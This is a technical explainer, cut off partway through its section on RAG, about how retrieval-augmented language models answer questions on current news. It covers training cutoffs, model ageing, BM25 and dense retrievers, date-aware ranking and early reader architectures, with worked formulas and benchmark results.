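# Retrieval-augmented language models for questions about current events: how they use the news and how much it helps

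## Why language models need retrieval to answer questions about the news

A retrieval-augmented language model answers a question in two steps. It first fetches documents from a collection, such as a news archive or the web, and then passes them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer. Questions about current events are the clearest case for such a system, because a language model alone has no access to information about what happened last week.

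A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces sentences by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, of which current systems have billions. Developers set these weights by training the model on an enormous quantity of text, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. If thousands of pages continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris", the trained model will too. But the weights contain no table of facts that someone could correct line by line, and once training ends they don't change until the developer releases a new version.

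A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. *Claude Fable 5*, a specification page from the AI company Anthropic, gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June 2026, so the model was about five months behind on its first day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. Three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic suspended access to it to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. No training text could have covered these events, so Anthropic did the retrieval by hand for this one story, describing it in the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces the text, which adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

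Published cutoffs are only a rough guide to where a model's knowledge ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a large set of models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their scores dropped. Scores for Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, dropped in late 2024, which agrees with its declared cutoff of November 2024, although the model gave November 2023 when asked. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from an average of 1.25 points out of 2 on events before February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later events. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, most of a year before its declared cutoff. It declined only 32% of the questions about later events and answered most of the rest wrongly.

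Old copies of web pages explain part of the mismatch. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which month's wording each model predicted best. RedPajama, an open model whose training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best matched versions from 2019. New web crawls contain a lot of old text, and deduplication software misses near-copies, so outdated copies can outnumber current ones.

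### How quickly a model falls behind

The early measurement of this ageing came from the laboratory DeepMind. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, used perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a test text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(word i | all the words before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next word were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

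The researchers trained pairs of models with the same architecture on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair saw only documents from before October 2017, while the control also saw documents from 2018 and 2019. Both then predicted the same 24,000 unseen documents from those two years, 1,000 for each month. The control was needed because some months have longer or harder articles, which could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of outdated training data. On a public collection of news articles, the outdated model's perplexity was 22.45 against the control's 21.11, which is 6% worse. It was 16% worse on a larger news collection (21.33 against 18.38) and 8% worse on abstracts of scientific papers. The gap also grew month by month. Predictions of names and numbers worsened most, and predictions about politics and sport worsened faster than those about lifestyle topics, which is a problem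 for anyone who wants to ask about the news.

Lazaridou and her colleagues also trained a larger model, with 448 million weights instead of 287 million. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall, but it deteriorated at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller model trained on recent text had lower perplexity. Both models are tiny by present standards, and a 1.6-fold difference in size is weak evidence about models a thousand times bigger. The case for retrieval doesn't really depend on this result, because no model, whatever its size, can learn from training about an event that no training document describes.

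The study points to the remedy by showing that a model can use a new word in its input without any change to its weights. The researchers looked at words that were frequent in the test documents but rare or absent in the older training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent from the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The outdated model's perplexity on such a word was about 695 the first time it appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still within the text the model could take in, and over 2,700 if it was not.

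Question answering showed the same contrast. The researchers wrote 438 questions of the form "Who is the [government role] of [country] in [month and year]?" and put those about 2019 to models whose training text ended in different years from 2012 to 2019. The models had to answer from their weights, and accuracy was substantially lower for those whose training text ended earlier. In another test, the researchers supplied the news article with each question. Models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 did equally well on 10,000 questions about 2009 articles, both with an F1 score of 0.47 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for overlapping words). However, the models' training text ended only a year apart, and the answers could be copied straight from the articles.

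### What kind of answer the question needs

How much retrieval can help depends on how long the answer stays true. For example, the answer to "Which hospital admitted Pope Francis on 14 February 2025?" is Gemelli Hospital in Rome, and that will not change. One accurate article is enough to answer the question, and it hardly matters whether the article was published that afternoon or a month later.

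The answer to "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" changes over time. Jacinda Ardern took office in late October 2017, so a model whose training text ended that September would name her predecessor, Bill English. Retrieval can supply a newer report, but it can also supply an older one that was correct when it appeared, so the system has to find articles on the subject and compare their dates.

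Questions about a developing story are even harder to answer. In late February 2025, for example, reports on the pope's condition differed from day to day, partly because his condition changed and partly because early accounts are incomplete. At best, retrieval can return the latest reports with their dates, and the answer should state how current it is, with a phrase such as "as of this morning".

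Other questions are about events that have not happened yet. In February 2025 nobody could look up whether Britain would meet its new target for defence spending in 2027. An archive holds budgets, expert opinion and records of broken promises, all of which may improve a forecast, but no article in it contains the answer.

In all these cases the system must first recognise that the answer depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model applied older, less strict American standards without expressing any doubt, although the European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024. Nothing in the question's wording suggests that it concerns the news, so a system that searches only when a question looks topical would not have searched for the new limit.

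### One question from start to finish

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions that software generates from each day's news, includes this one: as of 26 February 2025, what share of GDP had the UK prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the country would spend on defence? The correct answer is 2.5%.

The system first turns the question into a query, perhaps "Starmer defence spending GDP", with a limit on the publication date. The retriever, which picks documents from a collection, scores the articles in the archive against the query and returns the top few. The system pastes these, or passages from them, into a single long input with the question at the end. The language model that takes in this input, called the reader, finds the sentence about the announcement and writes "2.5%". A well-designed system also gives the article's outlet and date.

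Both the retriever and the reader can make mistakes. Coverage of the announcement also mentioned 2.3%, roughly what Britain was already spending, and 3%, a longer-term ambition. Both figures are among the wrong options in the multiple-choice version of the question, and the reader could pick either by mistake. The retriever could return an article from April 2024, when Starmer's predecessor Rishi Sunak promised 2.5% by 2030. The reader would then give the right number but base it on the wrong promise. A model with a cutoff in mid-2024 could do the same without retrieval, which is one reason why models without retrieval rarely score zero on "new" questions.

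### Test conditions and measures

Experiments on these systems compare three conditions. In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the question, so it answers from its weights. In the retrieval condition, it also receives whatever the retriever found. In the oracle condition, the experimenters give it the article that contains the answer.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 40% of questions correctly closed-book, 85% with retrieval and 95% in the oracle condition. The search gain, accuracy with retrieval minus closed-book accuracy, is 45 percentage points. The 10 points between retrieval and oracle are mostly due to the retriever's failures, and the 5 points between oracle and 100% are due to misreading or faulty questions. A search gain can also be large simply because the closed-book score was very low, so all three scores are worth checking.

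Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. With four options, random guessing gives about 25%. For free-form answers, many researchers use exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the stored one, usually after the scoring program standardises capitals and punctuation. This method is easy to run but strict, sometimes unreasonably so. For example, the stored answer to the defence question is "2.5% of its GDP", so the reply "2.5%" would be marked wrong. Some studies instead use human graders or a second language model, which are more lenient but make mistakes of their own.

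Perplexity can be measured without a grader, but an improvement in perplexity may not improve accuracy. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of between 30 million and 3 billion weights and tested them with and without retrieved text. On most of their benchmarks, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for the smaller models. On the multiple-choice tests, however, the larger models gained more in accuracy, because a model gets a question right only if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other options. The 6% and 16% in *Mind the Gap* are therefore evidence that models age, but weak evidence of how many more questions an old model will get wrong.

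### Retraining on new text instead

Developers could instead keep the model's weights up to date, but retraining from scratch is too expensive to do for each day's news. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to continue training an existing model on recent text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 114 monthly snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024. Its continually updated model nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation, but only when the training mix included older text. Models trained on each new month alone lost much of their ability to predict text from earlier months.

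That is a real saving, but the result was measured in perplexity on web pages, and the gains on news questions are modest. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web text from after their cutoffs. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later events rose by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points. On true-or-false questions, the change ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 12.2. Across all the training settings, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained.

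The training text consisted of pages chosen for their educational value, and news articles might have worked better. The researchers partly tested this by writing extra questions from articles that were in the training text. The models improved about as much on these as on the other questions, and the researchers take this as reassurance that the models had not merely memorised pages. For someone who wants answers about the news, the result is discouraging, because training on the article that holds the answer brought no special benefit. A retrieval system instead gives the reader that article along with the question.

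Retraining is also slow. The developer has to gather the text, train the model on it, test the result and release it. Claude Fable 5 was released about five months after its training cutoff. A retriever can return an article as soon as the archive has indexed it. Lazaridou and colleagues tried updating a model continuously as new documents arrived. The model became outdated more slowly, and its perplexity on the newly common words fell from 110 to 66, but it still fell behind on news and forgot older material.

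Finally, Singh and colleagues point out that knowledge stored in a model's weights is hard to trace to its source. A closed-book model that answers "2.5%" may have learned the figure from Starmer's announcement or Sunak's promise, or may have guessed it, and nobody can tell which from the answer. A retrieval system can name an article and its date. The model may still misread the article, or cite it while answering from its weights, but a person can open the article and check whether it supports the figure.

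## Finding the right articles in a news archive

Checking a cited article is useful only if the retriever found a relevant one, and almost every article in a news archive is irrelevant to any given question. The non-profit Common Crawl's open news archive held 1.36 billion articles by April 2026. The retriever has to pick perhaps three or ten articles from a collection like this.

### Collecting and dating the articles

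Common Crawl's software finds articles through RSS feeds and news sitemaps, which are lists of new pages that publishers provide for software to read. It saves each page as raw HTML, including the menus and advertisements. For *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) used a program to extract the title, publication date and main text from the pages in the whole archive, which starts in August 2016. The median article is about 2,000 characters long, or roughly 330 words of English.

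The archive contains no paywalled articles, and it may be missing last night's news because the crawler reaches pages after a variable delay. Monthly volume fell from mid-2023, around the time many publishers began to block crawlers from Common Crawl and AI companies. Lazzaroni and colleagues warn that the mix of outlets may have changed, though they don't claim to have shown that the blocking caused the fall.

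A system that needs today's news can read publishers' feeds itself. The software behind *OKBench*, a daily question set, does this for 29 outlets, including the BBC, Reuters, Al Jazeera and TechCrunch, and keeps whatever they published in the past 24 hours. *Fundus* (2024), a news scraper, can read publishers' sites directly or pull articles from a chosen range of dates in the Common Crawl archive. A system can also send the query to a commercial search engine. This gives the broadest and freshest coverage, but the company's ranking method is secret and changes without notice, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly.

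Every article also needs a date, and there may be several to choose from. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, distinguish the insertion time, when a document entered the collection, from the event times mentioned in its text. An article from 26 February 2025 about Britain's defence target for 2027 has an insertion time in 2025 and an event time in 2027. Software that extracts dates also makes mistakes or finds no date. Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar (2026), in *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering*, assigned the date 1 January 1970 to passages from one collection if their software found no date in them. A filter for recent news would remove all of these passages, even the relevant ones.

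### Splitting and indexing

Many systems split articles into passages before indexing them. In *TempRetriever*, Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) split a *New York Times* archive into 19.9 million passages of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each one. The title helps because a passage from the middle of a story may refer to its subject only as "he" or "the company".

An index lets the retriever find candidates without reading the whole archive. Keyword search usually relies on an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. Lazzaroni and colleagues instead built a suffix array, which can locate any exact string of characters. A typical search across the whole archive took 6.5 milliseconds. Without the index, the same searches took 800 to 1,050 milliseconds on a single month of articles.

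The system then needs a query. The simplest choice is the user's unchanged question, but a language model can also write its own queries, as search agents do.

### Ranking by shared words

BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains. For a query q and a document d, the score is

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. Here f is the number of times w occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and L_avg is the average length in the archive. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which is higher for rarer words. In an archive of N documents, of which n contain the word, a common version is

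IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The constant k₁ controls how much repetition counts, and b controls how much length counts. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 articles and the query is "Starmer defence spending". One article reports the prime minister's announcement, and another covers military budgets across Europe and never mentions him. Both are of average length, so the length term equals 1.

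| Query word | Articles containing it | IDF | Starmer article: count and score | European article: count and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer | 20 | 3.9 | 4 times, 6.0 | 0 times, 0 |
| defence | 60 | 2.8 | 3 times, 4.1 | 6 times, 4.6 |
| spending | 100 | 2.3 | 2 times, 3.0 | 6 times, 3.8 |
| Total | | | 13.1 | 8.4 |

The European article contains more query words in total, 12 against 9, but ranks lower because it lacks the rare word. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, so going from three mentions of "defence" to six adds only half a point. If the Starmer article were twice the average length, its score would drop to about 12, because a long article is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

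### Ranking by learned vectors

BM25 gives no credit to an article that says "military budget" when the query says "defence spending". Dense retrieval tries to fix this. An encoder, which is a small language model, turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and training pushes the vector of a question towards the vectors of passages that answer it. The best-known early system is Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built with one encoder for questions and another for passages. The score is the dot product of the two vectors:

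sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_m p_m

With vectors of only three numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.86 against a passage at (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and 0.24 against one at (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). *RocketQA* (2020) points out that encoding questions and passages separately lets the system compute all the passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives, the system only has to encode it and look up the nearest passages.

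Karpukhin and colleagues found that DPR beat BM25 by 9 to 19 percentage points in top-20 accuracy on most of the question sets they tried. Top-20 accuracy is the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages retrieved contains the answer.

A single vector has to summarise a whole passage, so details get lost. *ColBERT* (2020) introduced a retriever that keeps one vector per token instead. For each query token it finds the most similar token in the document, and then it adds up these best similarities:

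S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (Qᵢ · Dⱼ)

For the query above, an article containing "Starmer", "military" and "budget" might get 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.50. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) describes this scoring as a soft form of keyword matching. If identical tokens had a similarity of 1 and all other pairs 0, the formula would count the query words that appear in the document. The method needs a lot of storage because the index holds a vector for every token in the archive.

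The most thorough method is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage together and scores the passage's relevance. It cannot compute anything before the question is asked, so it is far too slow to run on a whole archive. Systems therefore collect candidates with BM25 or dense retrieval and rerank them with the cross-encoder. Agarwal and colleagues reranked 80 candidates this way. ColBERT can also serve as the reranker. Reranking cannot recover an article that is missing from the candidates.

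### A test on one day's news

*OKBench* compares these retrievers using the past day's news articles in each run. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions about each article. Each question has four options, and the correct one is copied word for word from the article. A second prompt instructs the model to reject questions that refer to "the article", leave the date unclear or fail to name the people involved. A run yields about 2,000 questions and costs roughly four dollars. The main experiments used 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025.

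Li and colleagues had people check samples of the output. Four students, who could also choose "I do not know", answered 10 of 100 questions correctly before reading the articles and all 100 afterwards. Another panel judged 92% of 200 questions to be clear, but only 66% to be both clear and fresh. For example, the question of when the boxer George Foreman was born can be answered without that day's news.

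The stale questions and the chance of guessing correctly among four options help explain why the closed-book scores are well above zero. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, scored 30.9% closed-book and 94.8% in the oracle condition. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60.0% and 96.6%. In an open-ended version of the test, the closed-book scores fell to 2.7% for Llama and 17.7% for GPT-4o. The smallest models, with about a billion weights or fewer, reached only 55 to 59% on the multiple-choice questions even when given the right article, so their main limitation was reading comprehension.

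In the retrieval condition, Li and colleagues searched archives covering the past one, five and ten days and gave Llama-3.1-8B the top three results. These are its accuracies:

| Retriever | One-day archive | Five-day archive | Ten-day archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| ColBERT (version 2) | 86.1% | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| DPR | 77.7% | 70.9% | 68.6% |

BM25 came within 1.3 points of the oracle score on the one-day archive, and its score fell the least as the archive grew. The ranking of retrievers hardly changed with the choice of reader. On the one-day archive, BM25 gave the best accuracy for 17 of the 19 readers tested. The other two were tiny models for which ColBERT was ahead by less than a point.

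This reverses the result of Karpukhin and colleagues. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. News questions are full of names and event-specific words, which BM25 weights heavily because they are rare. The dense retrievers were also trained on other kinds of text, DPR on questions that Wikipedia answers and ColBERT on web searches. An encoder has had little chance to learn a useful vector for someone who first appeared in the news this week, whereas BM25 only has to match the spelling of the name. The experiment is good evidence that BM25 is hard to beat on this test. However, its newest dense retrievers were DPR, from 2020, and a 2021 version of ColBERT, so it is weak evidence about the dense retrievers of 2026.

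### Does the wording of the questions favour BM25?

This comparison probably favors BM25, which ranks articles by the words they share with the question. GPT-4.1 was given the article when it wrote each question, so it probably reused the article's words. Someone who hasn't read the article might ask "how much is Britain going to spend on the army?" and use almost none of the same words.

A similar problem appeared earlier with the retriever DPR, which did poorly on SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote after reading a passage. *Enhanced vectors for top-k document retrieval in Question Answering* (2022) attributes this partly to the overlap in wording between the questions and the passages.

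The objection can be tested with questions that contain names but weren't written from an article. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) made such questions by filling templates like "Where was [person] born?" with facts from Wikidata, a public database. BM25 still did better than DPR, and its top-20 accuracy on the birthplace questions was 49.9 points higher. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) ran the same set and got 70.8% for BM25 and 56.6% for DPR overall. So BM25 has an advantage on questions with names even without copied wording, at least against retrievers of that generation.

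That answers only part of the objection, because the template questions are about Wikipedia facts and all contain their subject's full name, which real users often leave out or misspell. Copied wording may well have widened BM25's lead on *OKBench*. Li and colleagues did not test reworded questions, which would measure this effect directly.

A search system can use both BM25 and DPR. Adding their scores gave 73.3% on the template questions, better than either alone. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* also trained a dense retriever to imitate BM25, and combining that retriever with DPR gave 74.0%.

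### From hit rate to accuracy

A retriever's hit rate is the share of questions for which it returns the right article. It is tempting to use this number to predict how accurate the whole system will be. Every question falls into one of two groups, those for which the retriever found the article and those for which it did not, so

accuracy = hit rate × accuracy when found + (1 − hit rate) × accuracy when missed

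This is true by definition. It becomes a prediction once we estimate the two accuracies on the right. The natural estimates are the oracle score for questions where the article was found and the closed-book score for the rest. On *OKBench*'s one-day archive, BM25 placed the source article in the top three for 69.15% of questions. With Llama-3.1-8B's scores, the prediction is

0.6915 × 94.81% + 0.3085 × 30.89% = 65.6% + 9.5% = 75.1%

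The measured accuracy was 93.5%, more than 18 points above the calculated figure. The same calculation gives too low a figure for all three retrievers. The last column of the table shows how accurate the reader would have to be on the questions the retriever missed for the calculated and measured accuracy to match, assuming the reader reached the oracle score on the rest.

| Retriever | Hit rate, top three | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Accuracy needed when missed |
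|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 69.2% | 75.1% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| ColBERT (version 2) | 61.3% | 70.1% | 86.1% | 72.4% |
| DPR | 53.4% | 65.0% | 77.7% | 58.0% |

Much of the gap probably comes from other articles that report the same fact. If GPT-4.1 wrote a question from the *Guardian*'s report on Starmer's announcement and the retriever returned the BBC's, this counts as a miss in the hit rate, but the reader can still find "2.5%". This would also explain why the figure in the last column is highest for BM25, which tends to return another article with the same names when it misses the source article.

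The closed-book score may also be a poor estimate for the missed questions, because a related article can help a model rule out wrong options even if it lacks the answer. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 30.9% is oddly low, since a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion weights, scored 42.9%. But using the 70-billion-weight model's 57.2% instead raises the prediction for BM25 only to 83%.

These effects probably don't account for everything. When the reader got only BM25's top result, the hit rate was 58.7% and the accuracy 90.5%, so the reader would have had to answer 84% of the questions for which BM25 missed the right article, using a single wrong one. Part of the problem may be the hit rates, which are all whole multiples of 1/470. The 2,350 questions come from 470 articles, with five questions per article, so Li and colleagues may have counted hits for only one question per article. ColBERT's top-three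 hit rate also rises slightly, from 46.2% to 47.7%, when the archive grows from five days to ten. Adding articles can only push the right one down the ranking, so something else must have changed between the two measurements.

For news questions, the share for which the retriever finds the source article underestimates accuracy. A better measure would be the share for which any of the retrieved text supports the answer. Abdallah and colleagues come closer to this by counting a passage as correct if it contains the answer. That can be too generous, because an answer such as "2.5%" can also appear in an article about inflation when the question is about something else.

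### Putting the date into the ranking

None of the scores described so far depends on when an article was published, so reports of Sunak's defence promise can match a question about Britain's defence target almost as well as reports of Starmer's.

The crudest way to search by date is to filter out everything outside a chosen range. This works well when the range is certain, but it misses articles that are a day outside the range or have the wrong date. A filter for recent documents can also remove an old text that still applies. Nam and colleagues, who work on regulations, give the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 still follow the old graduation rules.

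A softer remedy adds a bonus for recent articles. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h)

where age is in days and h is the half-life, the time after which the bonus halves. The default settings are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. Suppose that yesterday's article on Starmer has a similarity of 0.70 to the question and a ten-month-old article on Sunak has 0.80. The first scores 0.49 + 0.29 = 0.78. The second scores 0.56, since its bonus has shrunk to practically nothing.

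Grofsky tested this on descriptions of software vulnerabilities. The formula placed the newest relevant item in the top ten for 60% of queries, while ranking by similarity alone never did. The results depend heavily on the settings. On a collection of computer login records, the formula found the newest item every time with a tuned weight and never with the default one. It also failed if the system first narrowed the candidates to the few most similar, because the newest item was often not among them. *TEMPS* (2026) likewise found that the best weight for time ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across three sets of questions.

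A recency bonus is also wrong for questions about the past, such as what Britain had promised by May 2024. For these, the score should depend on how close the article's date is to the date in the question. *It's About Time* (Gade and Jetcheva, 2024) added a term proportional to 1 / (question date − document date) and excluded documents dated after the question. The method was tested on tennis results from 2019. The term made little difference to the answers when the questions carried a 2019 date, because the matching year in the text was enough. For questions with a 2020 date, it raised the share with the right passage ranked first from 24% to 64%.

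Abdallah and colleagues ran the most relevant test, on questions about the *New York Times* archive. They encoded the date as a second vector and attached it to the text vector, for questions and passages alike. The dot product of two such joined vectors is the sum of the separate dot products:

score = (question text · passage text) + (question date · passage date)

The top passage contained the answer for 69.8% of questions, up from 63.0% with ordinary DPR. But when Llama-3-8B answered from that passage, its exact-match accuracy rose only from 38.2% to 39.3%.

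The accounting identity may explain why. If accuracy on questions with a hit and accuracy on questions without one both stay fixed, overall accuracy rises by the increase in the hit rate multiplied by the difference between those two accuracies. Here the hit rate rose by 6.9 points and accuracy by 1.0 point, which implies a difference of only about 15 points. Llama-3 may have been able to answer many of the questions without retrieval, since they are about news from 1987 to 2007, and some passages that contained the right words may not have supported the answer. For events after a model's training cutoff, the difference should be much larger, and so should the benefit of better ranking.

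More elaborate schemes have not clearly done better. Agarwal and colleagues varied the date range with the question. They searched about four months either side of an exact date, a year either side of a named year and five years for a decade, and widened the range if they found nothing. On 193 questions about people and offices, this method scored 76.2% exact match, compared with 68.4% for a fixed range of two years either side. The two methods nearly tied on a second set of 77 questions, and the difference on a third set of 500 could have been due to chance. They also extracted answers with a simple program rather than a language model.

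All these methods need the date a question is about. Abdallah and colleagues trained a model to guess the year for questions that named no date, and it was right 20% of the time, with an average error of 3.5 years. Using these guesses, one version of their retriever ranked a passage containing the answer first for 41.7% of the test questions, compared with 41.9% for ordinary DPR. The date is easier to determine for questions about current events, because the system can usually use today's date.

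## Feeding retrieved text to the model: prepending, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder

In 2020, researchers published three ways to give the reader model both the question and the retrieved articles. The simplest is to insert an article into the model's input. RAG runs the model once for each passage and averages the resulting probabilities, while Fusion-in-Decoder encodes the passages separately and combines them as it writes the answer. Most systems now use the simplest method again, with far longer inputs.

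All of these readers are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each token, a transformer computes how relevant the other tokens in its input are and mixes in information from the most relevant ones, an operation called attention. Through attention, a name in an inserted article can raise the probability of the same name in the answer without any change to the model's weights.

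### Inserting an article into the input

Wang and McAllester (2020), in *On-The-Fly Information Retrieval Augmentation for Language Models*, worked on predicting news stories rather than answering questions about them. They reasoned that a prediction made in January about March's newspapers should change in February, once more has happened. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, without changing its weights.

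For each test story, the system takes the opening sentences as a search query and finds one earlier article in Gigaword, a large archive of newswire. It inserts this article after the opening and then computes the probability of the rest of the story:

opening sentences → search → one earlier article

opening sentences + earlier article + story so far → GPT-2 → probability of the next word

If S is the opening and C is the retrieved article, each word after the opening has the probability

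P(word i | S, C, the words between S and word i)

The article goes in the middle of the input. People call the method prepending because later systems put the article at the front.

A reprint of the test story would have made the task too easy, so Wang and McAllester filtered the top 20 search results. The chosen article had to come from a different outlet and to have appeared in the two weeks before the test story. They also capped its cosine similarity to the test story, a measure that compares word counts and runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical proportions. The cap was 60% of the similarity of the closest result. The test set was 8,045 *New York Times* stories from before 2008, which they chose to avoid text that GPT-2 had trained on. These are the perplexities:

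| Model | No article | One-sentence query | Two-sentence query | Five-sentence query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 35.15 | 29.29 | 30.54 | 32.38 |
| GPT-2 medium | 22.78 | 19.84 | 20.54 | 21.48 |
| GPT-2 large | 19.90 | 17.41 | 18.00 | 18.80 |
| GPT-2 small, after further training on newswire | 23.03 | 21.01 | 21.89 | 22.66 |

A one-sentence query worked best, although longer queries found slightly better articles. The first sentence of a news story usually summarises it, and the inserted article can only help with the text after the query, so a longer query leaves fewer words to improve. With an article, the medium model did about as well as the large model without one, although the large model has roughly twice as many weights.

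Wang and McAllester also tried event co-reference, which means deciding whether two phrases, such as "the quake" and "Tuesday's disaster", refer to the same event. They added GPT-2's vectors for each phrase to an existing system, with and without a retrieved article in GPT-2's input. The article raised the F1 score, here out of 100, from 85.2 to 85.4 within single documents and from 79.6 to 79.8 when phrases from different documents also had to be matched. Differences this small could be due to chance. But the test also left little room for improvement, since adding GPT-2 without an article had raised the scores by only 0.1.

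### Knowledge of the event or shared words?

An inserted article can lower perplexity without telling the model anything about the event, for example by showing it the style of newswire. Further training on newswire, which taught the small model that style, cut the gain from inserting an article from 17% to 9% (last row of the table). Small models trained from scratch on newswire still gained 10 to 13%. So style probably accounts for part of the original gain, but not all of it.

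The researchers also inserted irrelevant news articles into Wikipedia text. This raised perplexity by only about 1%, from 28.67 to 28.96 on one collection and from 25.38 to 25.68 on another. A bad search result therefore did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, but it could do much more in question answering, where a single wrong figure can become the answer. The test doesn't rule out the style explanation either, because the text to be predicted wasn't news. Inserting an unrelated news article into each news story would have been a better control.

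Shared words are harder to rule out as the source of the gain. Two reports on the same trial will both name the judge, the defendant and the town, and once these names are in the input, GPT-2 can predict them by copying. The filters removed near-copies, and the average cosine similarity in a sample of 100 pairs was only 0.15, so GPT-2 can't have been copying whole paragraphs. But it could still have copied names, and Wang and McAllester's preliminary analysis found that most of the gain was on words with a lot of content.

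RETRO, a DeepMind model, searches for similar text after every 64 tokens and feeds the results in through extra attention layers. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), which introduced RETRO, attributes some of its gain to copying and some to real use of the retrieved information. To measure copying directly, Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues trained their own version on a much smaller collection in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). For each token in the test text, they checked whether it and the tokens just before it also appeared in the retrieved text. Retrieval lowered the average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) by 11%, and nearly all of this came from tokens that did appear there. For the other tokens, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of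 Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) also reports that RETRO's gains correlated more strongly with the number of shared tokens than with similarity of meaning.

This is less damaging for question answering than it sounds. A reader model that copies "2.5%" from yesterday's report on defence spending has answered the question, and Norlund and colleagues would count that token as overlap. But perplexity gives predicting that figure no more weight than predicting the prime minister's name for the fifth time.

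### RAG: averaging over passages

A system that inserts one article depends entirely on its top search result. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG for a model in which several passages contribute to the answer. Its retriever was DPR, described earlier, which searched 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Its reader was BART, a model with 400 million weights.

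The training data contain questions and answers but don't record which passage supports each answer. RAG therefore treats the passage as a hidden variable and adds up the answer's probability over the possible passages, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. The retriever provides the weights by turning its scores for the top passages into probabilities:

p(z | x) = exp(score of z) / Σ exp(score of each retrieved passage)

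Here x is the question and z is a passage. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of adding up the probability of an answer y, which consists of the tokens y₁ to y_N:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y₁ … y_(i−1))

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_i | x, z, y₁ … y_(i−1))

RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer from each passage and then averages. RAG-Token averages after every token. With two passages, the flow is

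question + passage 1 → reader → probabilities × weight of passage 1

question + passage 2 → reader → probabilities × weight of passage 2

sum of the two → answer

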